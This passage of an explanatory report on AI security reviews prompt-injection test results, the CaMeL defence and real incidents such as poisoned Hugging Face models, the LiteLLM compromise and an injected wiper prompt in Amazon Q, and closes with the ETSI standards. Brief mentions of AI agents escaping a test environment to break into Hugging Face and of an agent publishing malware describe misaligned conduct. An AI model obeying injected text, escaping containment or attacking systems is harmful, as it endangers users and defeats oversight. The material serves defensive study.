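| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

On the coding part of the fixed test, an attacker with 15 tries had only a 0.3% chance of succeeding. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker unrealistic because it practised on the scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker would know the target less well and might be noticed after many failures. That is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast. But the browsing result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody designed those attacks to get past the safeguards they faced. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, zero breaches in 110 would be compatible with a true rate of up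 to about 2.7%, by the 3/N rule.

Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the safeguard diverted about 64% of requests, and all the successful injections were among them. A safeguard against hacking misuse had thus exposed the system to prompt injection. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this result may overstate its resistance, because the diverted requests could have contained the most effective attacks.

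The column that matters to an attacker who can send only one letter is the success rate per attempt, while an attacker who can keep trying cares about how many scenarios eventually break. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 86% after only ten. The attack evidently succeeds quickly in some scenarios and keeps failing in others, however often it is repeated. An attacker can also send the same message to many people. With a success rate of 0.1%, an e-mail to a thousand similar assistants would take over one of them on average.

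### Stronger attackers

AI systems now search for injections themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, used 16 AI agents working in eight teams. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model take one harmless action unrelated to the user's request. For example, a model booking a tutoring session might also record someone's vital signs. The agents shared notes, looked at each other's best attempts and could test up to 320 injections per scenario.

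The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. Three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each withstood it in only 1% of scenarios. The attackers in these tests also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on any of three weaker Gemini models instead, Argon withstood every attack within 150 tries, so a developer who had tested only with those attackers would have reported perfect protection.

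Attackers also improve by remembering what worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 35% of attacks when the attacking agents started with no stored strategies and could not add any, but only 5% when they could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios.

These figures probably overstate the danger to someone using a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. The requested actions were also harmless, so a model's tendency to avoid causing harm gave it no protection. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a different attacking model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 tries per scenario. An older, publicly available attack succeeded in 2 of 80.

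### Asking a person to confirm

A system can ask its user before it sends an e-mail or deletes a file. If the software enforces this, no such action can happen without approval, but the user may still approve a harmful one. Penligent, a security vendor, cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests are presumably legitimate, but people who approve almost everything soon stop reading them. Confirmation is likely to work best when requests are rare and state the consequences clearly, for example that the assistant is about to send a named patient's file to an address outside the hospital.

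### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Some designs assume the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and limit what can happen when it does. One rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a letter from outside would lose access to patient files and e-mail. The rule is easy to enforce in ordinary code, but the assistant could no longer compare the letter with the patient's record.

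CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is meant to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL splits the work between two models. Suppose the secretary asks the assistant to summarise a letter and e-mail the summary to the referring doctor. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the letter and returns the doctor's address and the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

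An order in the letter to fetch another patient's file has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the planning model never sees the letter. The attacker could still write a false address where the doctor's should be. Separating the two models would not stop this, but the label shows that the address came from the letter, and the hospital's policy could forbid sending patient data to any address outside its own directory. This design is close to a parameterised query for the whole system, since the letter can only supply values to a program that already exists. David C's argument rules out such a boundary inside the model but not around it, and the NCSC article recommends safeguards of this kind.

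The guarantee covers only actions and the movement of data. A false statement in the letter can still end up in the summary, and a badly written policy can let data out. A task such as "do whatever this letter asks" is also hard to plan before anyone has read the letter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The same paper compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which runs an agent in an isolated environment with limited permissions. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to send e-mail, an injected order can still make it send private data in a plausible message.

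Strict policies also block legitimate work. A new clinic's address will not be in the hospital's directory, so either a person approves the e-mail or the task fails. Attack-success rates do not measure these delays and failures, so an agent that refused every action would score perfectly. To compare defences fairly, a buyer would also need to know how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with each switched on. The injection results from Anthropic and from Kurakin and colleagues include only how often attacks succeed.

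### Whether developers expect a complete solution

Leading developers do not promise a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google says in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it does not expect any single defence to solve it entirely. Although Gemini achieved near-perfect scores on fixed attacks, Kurakin and colleagues call the problem "quite far from solved" and recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on a hardened model alone.

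The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is more hopeful, based on a browsing test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is real progress for one kind of task, but the model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting. In coding, the stronger attacker broke Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, both with and without extra safeguards.

David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have taken protective measures, and to record what the model reads and which tools it calls. An attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

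## What attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

How much residual risk an organisation can accept depends partly on how often attackers use these methods in practice. Few cases are public, and only some involve confirmed harm. In others, attackers got malicious code into a real product but failed to make it work, or researchers broke into live systems only to show that they could. Most of these attackers and researchers got in through stolen access keys, careless settings or copied names, and few exploited a flaw in a model.

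### Tax fraud with other people's faces

In China, two men surnamed Wu and Zhou got past a government platform's face-recognition check to issue fake tax invoices. They bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Biometric Update reports that they animated the photographs so that the faces appeared to nod, blink and open their mouths. An app then fed the video to the identity check in place of a live camera feed. Shanghai authorities announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted both men.

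Published accounts disagree about the sums involved. The South China Morning Post reports that the invoices were worth US$76.2 million, while Biometric Update reports that the men allegedly made that amount. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, cites losses of over $77 million. People who sell fake invoices usually earn a fraction of the face value, so the men probably made much less than these figures.

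The men did not need an adversarial example, although MITRE calls the case an adversarial attack. The face in each video belonged to the person they were impersonating, so the recognition model identified it correctly. The liveness check failed, though it is supposed to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. As with the forged CT scans, nothing proved where the images had come from.

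The same approach still worked years later in a test. Banks run "Know Your Customer" checks to confirm the identity of people who open accounts remotely. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how staff at the biometric firm iProov passed such a check under a false identity, using widely available face-swap tools and virtual camera software. Because they did this in a test environment, it is weaker evidence about any particular bank.

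### Model files that run code

Most organisations build AI systems partly from components made by others, such as pre-trained models from sharing platforms like Hugging Face and software packages from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. An attacker who tampers with one popular download can reach thousands of organisations without targeting any of them individually.

Pickle, a common file format for AI models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, which are just numbers. Loading a Pickle file runs whatever instructions its author included, and these can start other programs. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that used such instructions to give an outsider remote control of the user's computer.

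Safer formats store only the numbers, but some models have an unusual structure and come with their own Python code. The loading software runs that code if the user switches on a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern. In June 2026 the firm Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used loading library. The flaw let code hidden in a model's configuration file run even with trust_remote_code off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026).

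In September 2026, attackers began a campaign on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. The most popular contained no model, only a script that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

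Users had downloaded the fakes more than 32,000 times, although many downloads may not have led to an infection. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Hugging Face's scanners, which looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, missed the threat. The researchers found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

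### Copied names

The attacker in that campaign relied on users recognising the name Qwen2. In May 2026 someone else copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, including nearly all of its description, and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These figures were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Attackers can therefore fake the popularity that a buyer might take as a sign of safety.

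TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned "skills" (add-ons that teach an AI agent a new task) and later added code that steals login details. Because the copies were harmless at first, anyone who checked them only at installation would have missed the attack.

Estimates of how many shared models are dangerous vary widely. According to The Next Web (2026), the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the firm malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models.

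The two firms were counting different things. Protect AI's figure includes anything that looks risky, such as a file in an unsafe format. malspark looked at one file type, focusing on chat templates, the small scripts that format a conversation before a model processes it. Three of its five models had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents, a kind of prompt injection by the supplier. An older result suggests how far the two measures can differ. The firm JFrog found roughly 100 models that did something hidden when loaded, but judged only ten "truly malicious", according to HITB (2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless experiments.

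### Compromised software packages

An attacker can also tamper with a package that developers already trust. In December 2024 attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found a cryptocurrency miner in them (*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, 2024). For the first two versions, the attackers planted their code in files stored in the automated system that builds the package. They released the other two with an old access key that the project had never cancelled, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

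Users exposed the attack on the Ultralytics package. One noticed that the published package differed from the project's public source code, and another reported that a processor had jumped to full load (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). Public build records then helped investigators work out how each version had been published.

A more damaging attack in March 2026 hit LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a tool that checks software for vulnerabilities. The attackers compromised Trivy, which gave them a key for publishing LiteLLM. They then released versions that collected passwords and other access keys from every computer that installed them. Attackers can use keys stolen this way to compromise further packages.

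PyPI withdrew the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time computers had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Downloads averaged about 780 a minute, nearly half of LiteLLM's normal rate, because many users had set their systems to fetch the latest version automatically. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, across "critical industries" that it does not name.

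One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) cites unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets and project details had leaked. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Halborn (2026), a security vendor, points out that someone who knows how a developer collects its data could poison that data more effectively. So an ordinary break-in can make a later attack on a model easier.

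Trend Micro attributes the discovery to luck. The malware had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed, and Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed better-written malware. That may go too far, because the same PyPI report describes a similar attack on another package, telnyx, which trusted volunteers reported and PyPI's automatic system then blocked within four hours. But those volunteers may already have been on alert because of the LiteLLM attack.

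PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any version less than, for example, three days old. This would have protected users from the March malware, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. If nearly everyone waited, fewer early users would notice problems, and detection would depend more on people who deliberately scan new packages.

In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that they used stolen credentials for GitHub, where developers keep their source code, both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step adds little protection when attackers can pass it with the same stolen credentials.

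### Attacks that failed

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an access key with broader permissions than it needed. The release contained a prompt injection intended to make the assistant delete data, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its lifetime. AWS says a syntax error kept the code from running, so the attacker's mistake prevented the damage rather than any safeguard.

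Hugging Face stopped another attack within a day. In November 2026 an AI agent published a fake Llama model containing a program that steals access keys. The program first ran on the agent's own computer and posted the agent's keys online, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The security firm JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

### Break-ins at Anthropic and Hugging Face

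In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had entered some of its business systems. The researchers were taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, gives both sides' accounts.

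Cathedral says its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours, through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies that ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations.

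Anthropic says that the researchers reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact and account details, but not customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. It also says that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

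Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He judged the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Neither account suggests that anyone exploited a flaw in an AI model.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes the investigations, bills and task forces that followed, which made AI security a major political issue.

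### Stealing a model

An attacker can steal a model without breaking in, by asking it enough questions. Suppose a bank's loan model calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b

from 30 numbers in an application, and shows the applicant the score. The thief submits one application, then 30 more that each change a single number. Dividing each change in the score by the change in that number gives the weight, and the first application then gives b. After 31 queries, the thief has an exact copy.

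If the bank shows only "approved" or "rejected", the thief can still find the value at which each number changes the decision by halving the search range with each query. Ten queries per number narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. About 300 queries therefore reveal the relative sizes of the weights, if each number can change the decision by itself.

Deep networks are too complicated to solve this way. The thief instead collects many inputs and outputs and uses them to train an approximate copy, and this copy is often good enough for preparing transfer attacks. MITRE's early list of incidents, *Case Studies Page*, includes an attack on Proofpoint's e-mail filter. Researchers trained a copy on the scores the filter gave to messages, then used the copy to write messages that the real filter rated as safer.

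Stolen weights are more valuable because they are an exact copy of the model. With white-box access, the thief can calculate gradients directly, test millions of altered inputs in private and send only one that works. Query limits and alarms for suspicious behaviour do little to stop this, since the target receives a single input that may look normal. The owner cannot take the copy back or solve the problem by changing a password, and would have to retrain or replace the model. Attacks prepared on the old version might still work on the new one.

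In March 2023 someone posted on a public forum the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to approved researchers. According to Halborn, unauthorised people used Mythos in April 2026, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. They could query the model, but this did not give them its weights.

### AI-specific flaws or ordinary security failures

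It is hard to count attacks that exploit flaws particular to AI from the entries in incident databases. The OECD's monitor classes the March attack on LiteLLM as an "AI Incident" because it treats the package as an AI system, but the attackers used a stolen key and ordinary malware. A separate entry, OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), covers the same attack, focusing on its effect on Mercor. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for the classification, so someone would have to reread the cases before drawing statistics from them.

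MITRE's catalogue is more carefully edited, but it collects attack methods and examples and does not measure how often attacks happen. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 outside organisations, including five banks and a hospital company, added more than 20 case studies. The project also made new cases easier to submit, so a longer list does not necessarily mean more attacks.

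The cases described here can at least be sorted by the weakness that let the attacker in.

| Case | Way in | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax invoices | Video accepted as a live person | Partly |
| Ultralytics | Build system and old access key | No |
| Amazon Q | Access key with excessive permissions | No, but the planted text was a prompt injection |
| LiteLLM, March and October | Stolen keys and credentials | No |
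| Fake Privacy Filter | Copied name and description | No |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Permission to run a model's code | No, though AI tools made the practice common |
| Models found by malspark | Malicious files and chat templates | Partly |
| Anthropic | Outside business software | No |

This is not a random sample, and it leans towards software suppliers, whose failures are relatively public. But some of the recent malicious attacks that Liaghati (2025) included in *MITRE ATLAS* were also on the computers that host AI systems, "not part of the actual model".

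By contrast, most of the 11 cases on MITRE's early list involve AI-specific flaws, but researchers or companies' own test teams carried out most of those attacks. The clearest exception, apart from the tax fraud, is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to write abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. So the evidence that models can be attacked comes mainly from researchers, while known criminal attacks have mostly used older methods.

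None of these cases involves an altered medical scan, a manipulated loan score or a deceived power-grid monitor. This is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because they would be among the hardest to notice.

### Why the record is thin

Three explanations could account for so few known attacks on models. Attackers may rarely try, victims may fail to notice, or they may notice and keep quiet. If N is the true number of attacks, d the share that victims detect and r the share of those that they report, then

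recorded attacks = N × d × r.

Three recorded attacks could mean that only three happened and victims detected and reported them all, or equally that 300 happened, of which victims detected 30 and reported three.

N may be small, because a thief who can buy photographs or steal an access key does not need to calculate an adversarial example, and one who mines cryptocurrency can make money without knowing anything about the victim's model. This argument is weaker for someone who wants to change one particular diagnosis or get one loan approved, because a general-purpose password-stealing program would not do that directly.

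The known cases also suggest that d is low. Users noticed the Ultralytics attack because it overloaded a processor and the LiteLLM attack because it caused a crash, and the people behind the fake Qwen2 models left their own files where others could find them. An altered X-ray would not cause a crash, and its result would look like any other wrong answer. Even conspicuous activity can go unnoticed. McKinney and Python (2026) write in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that AI developers discovered most of that year's break-ins by their own agents long afterwards, because the developers had monitored the tests poorly.

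A company that has been attacked but has lost no personal data may have no duty to tell anyone, and publicity could drive customers away. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but a company cannot report an attack it has mistaken for an ordinary error.

Organisations could estimate d, the share of attacks they detect, by staging attacks on their own systems without warning the staff who monitor those systems. If staff caught nine in ten staged attacks and still found almost no real ones, attacks would probably be rare. If they caught only one in ten, the lack of real cases would be very weak evidence that attacks are rare. The staged attacks would have to resemble what a capable attacker would do, and a hospital would need to run them on test patients' files.

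Storing inputs would also help, because a hospital that keeps the exact image its model received can later compare it with the scanner's signed original or run it through a detector for adversarial changes. Investigators could check a random sample of serious errors this way, including those where nobody suspected an attack.

Two independent databases would also allow a rough estimate of how many reported or detectable incidents both had missed. If one lists n₁ incidents, the other lists n₂, and m appear in both, the total is about

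n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one database lists 40 incidents, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100, although the two together list only 58. The method assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. If both databases rely on the same news stories, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. The method also cannot count attacks that no victim noticed, which only staged attacks and stored inputs could help to reveal.

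## What do security standards tell AI developers to do?

Too few attacks on AI models are known for developers to learn from them which precautions work, the way aircraft makers learn from crash investigations. Security standards instead give developers the collected judgement of experts. A standard is a published set of requirements, usually agreed on by a committee of companies, government bodies and researchers. Companies follow it by choice unless a law, regulator or customer requires it.

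### From secure software to secure AI

For decades, software suppliers sold programs with well-known kinds of flaws and left customers to install fixes, change default passwords and buy protective tools. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published that April by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ten agencies from seven countries asked suppliers to take on more of this work. CISA explained the guidance by quoting the US National Cybersecurity Strategy's view that end users "bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

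A product is secure by design if its supplier makes security decisions and tests for security from the first design stage, and secure by default if it arrives with its protective settings already on. The US agencies and 15 international partners released a revised version of the secure-by-design guidance in October 2023, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Secure by Design Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk Overview* (2024).

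The approach works best where one design decision removes a whole class of flaws. For example, the agencies recommended parameterised queries, which stop database injection, and programming languages that prevent memory errors. A scan viewer written in one of those languages would probably not have had the MicroDicom bug. AI developers have no equivalent choice for a model's learned behaviour. No programming language rules out adversarial examples or backdoors, so developers can only limit the harm these cause.

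The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on these guidelines. In a 2024 public consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

### The ETSI baseline

The UK government wrote the code partly so that ETSI could turn it into an international standard. In April 2025, ETSI published almost the same text as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then consulted industry, governments and academics through the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the result as European Standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

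The standard has 13 principles in five phases, which follow an AI system from the first plans to its disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
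| Secure deployment | 10. Inform and support users and affected people |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* counts 72 more detailed provisions under these headings. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can comply without doing anything marked "should". In the April 2025 text, 49 of the 72 provisions contain a "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Some of the recommendations might matter a great deal to a buyer. ETSI requires companies to test a system before release but only recommends that the testers be independent. It requires operators to log what the system does but only recommends that they analyse the logs.

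ETSI's most demanding provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No image classifier meets this requirement if it is read literally, since even the best defended model on the easiest benchmark failed on about a quarter of attacked images. ETSI also accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain" after protective measures. The provision can therefore only mean reasonable resistance, and ETSI gives no figure for what is reasonable.

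### Applying the baseline to a hospital

If a hospital buys a system like the one at Changi, which scores chest X-rays and moves urgent ones up the list, ETSI would call the supplier the developer and the hospital the system operator. The hospital is also a data custodian, because it controls the scans. If it fine-tunes the model on those scans, it becomes a developer too and takes on a developer's duties.

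The work starts with a threat model, which helps the hospital decide which defences to pay for. ETSI recommends that it cover attacks such as "data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference", the last two of which reveal information about the training data. These are only examples, and a team that checked only for them would miss the altered X-ray. The supplier and the hospital also have to reconsider the risks whenever someone introduces a new setting. For example, a setting might let the software reorder the list instead of only displaying an urgency level, and an altered scan could then delay a patient far more easily.

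Some design provisions stop attacks. Developers have to manage the risk from functions a product does not need, such as a model's ability to read text when its only job is to score images. A plain image classifier cannot obey an instruction hidden in an X-ray, so choosing one removes prompt injection from the scoring step. The system's permissions on other systems must also be "only provided as required for functionality". The scoring model needs to read new images and write an urgency level, but it does not need to send e-mail, so it should not have permission to. Someone who took it over could still reorder the list but could not use it to e-mail patient files to an outsider.

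The hospital and the supplier each have to keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect. The hospital's would include the model file, the image store and the viewing software, with their versions. When someone publishes a bug in the image store, staff can then check whether they run a vulnerable version. The supplier also has to "release cryptographic hashes for model components". A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight in the model changes its hash. If the hospital recalculates the hash every time the system starts and compares it with the supplier's, it can detect whether an intruder has replaced the model on its server, but not whether the model already had a backdoor when the supplier calculated the hash.

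Both parties must assess the AI-specific risks of outside components and "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". Checking where a download came from would expose copies like the fake Qwen2 models, and re-running evaluations would expose a model that is less accurate than advertised, but neither would find a backdoor with a secret trigger. The hospital may use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds other safeguards. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification.

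ETSI says that discovery of poisoned public data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". It therefore requires developers to record how they obtained public data and where it came from. It only recommends recording the web address and date of each download. But a developer who learns that a medical website carried false articles last March would need both the address and the date to find out whether those articles are in the training data. These records make cleaning up faster, but they do not keep poison out. They would not help with poison that nobody can recognise, such as phantom transfer.

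Before release, the supplier must test the model as part of a security assessment, and the hospital must test the system before using it. Competent testers could discover that a faint noise pattern makes the model label critical scans as normal. But ETSI does not specify how strong the test attacks must be. A supplier could use only the one-step attack from 2014, or a fixed list of attacks, and learn little about how the model would perform against an attacker who adapts.

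Developers must provide security updates "where possible". An update can repair the scan viewer completely, whereas retraining a model on known adversarial examples only makes new ones harder to find. When there is no fix, ETSI requires a contingency plan. This hospital could switch off the sorting and read scans in order of arrival, but that would delay critical scans, which waited far longer at Changi without AI. Updates can also introduce an attack, as happened with LiteLLM. ETSI recommends testing a major update as if it were a new model, which would catch a crude attack but probably not a well-hidden one.

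Monitoring is better at catching large attacks than small ones. Suppose the system normally marks 20 scans a month as showing a collapsed lung. Chance alone would typically make this number vary by four or five (the square root of 20), so the hospital would probably notice if an attacker hid ten cases, but not if they hid one. The hospital could do better by comparing each scan's urgency level with the doctor's signed report. This would reveal scans that the model scored as normal but in which the doctor saw a collapsed lung. The check would come too late for those patients, and it would miss forgeries that fool both the model and the doctor.

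When the hospital retires the system, it has to securely delete the data and configuration details. Otherwise, someone who finds a discarded server could get patients' scans and white-box access to the model. Deletion doesn't remove copies that were stolen earlier.

### Proofs about the software around the model

Programmers can sometimes go beyond testing by using formal verification, in which they write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover all possible inputs, while tests cover only the ones someone tried. The method used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

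Language models can now write some of these proofs, which should make the method cheaper. Each proof has precise limits. For example, it might show that a program for unpacking compressed files cannot crash with a memory error, as long as the program does one thing at a time and the file is below a set size.

A similar proof for the software that opens scans could rule out the kind of bug that let a malicious image file take over a computer. It would not show that the model's scores are right, because verified software does the arithmetic correctly even when the weights are poisoned. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody can write a formula for "recognises a collapsed lung". Developers can prove narrower properties of a model, such as that small pixel changes will not alter its answer. They could also verify the ordinary code that checks an AI agent's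 tool calls, since that code follows explicit rules.

### Signing model files

A hash protects a model file only if the hospital gets the right hash. An attacker who controls the supplier's download page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature would stop this, so signing a model is safer than publishing only its hash, which is all ETSI requires.

Today's digital signatures may become insecure while the products that rely on them are still in use. Most use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, two of which (FIPS 204 and FIPS 205) are for signatures.

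An attacker who could forge signatures could sign a tampered model in the supplier's name, and the hospital's check would accept it. Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more, so suppliers should be able to replace the signature method in products already in use. Suppliers can re-sign existing models with a post-quantum method before anyone learns to forge the old signatures. Secret weights are harder to protect because someone may already have recorded an encrypted copy and could decrypt it later.

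### How testable the provisions are

An assessor can check some of ETSI's provisions in minutes, such as whether the supplier has published hashes or has an inventory, a recovery plan or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. These documents may still be of poor quality. Provisions about results are much harder to check, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system withstands attacks or whether the protection of its weights is "proportionate". ETSI also lets operators take cost into account when they choose safeguards, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This test is poorly suited to a hospital, because patients bear most of the risk.

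A testable version of the provision on withstanding attacks would specify the attacker, the limits and the pass mark. For example, it could give an independent team white-box access, two weeks to adapt its attacks, and permission to change each pixel by one brightness step out of 255. The system would pass if the team could push fewer than 1% of critical scans to a lower urgency level. Testers would need about 300 critical scans with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, by the 3/N rule. The Changi study had 28, so even zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Hospitals would probably have to pool their scans.

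Vaguer wording makes sense partly because ETSI's text covers loan models and chatbots as well as scan readers, and no single limit would suit them all. A pass mark chosen in 2025 might also be far too easy by 2027, because attackers improve. ETSI leaves the details of assessment to a companion document, TS 104 216. In another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI explains how companies can turn broad requirements into criteria and keep collecting evidence as a system changes. But if each supplier chooses its own criteria, two compliant products may have passed very different tests.

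### NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST has adapted its general security documents to AI. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a widely used list of security goals, and in December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these areas deals with flaws like those in the hospital example.

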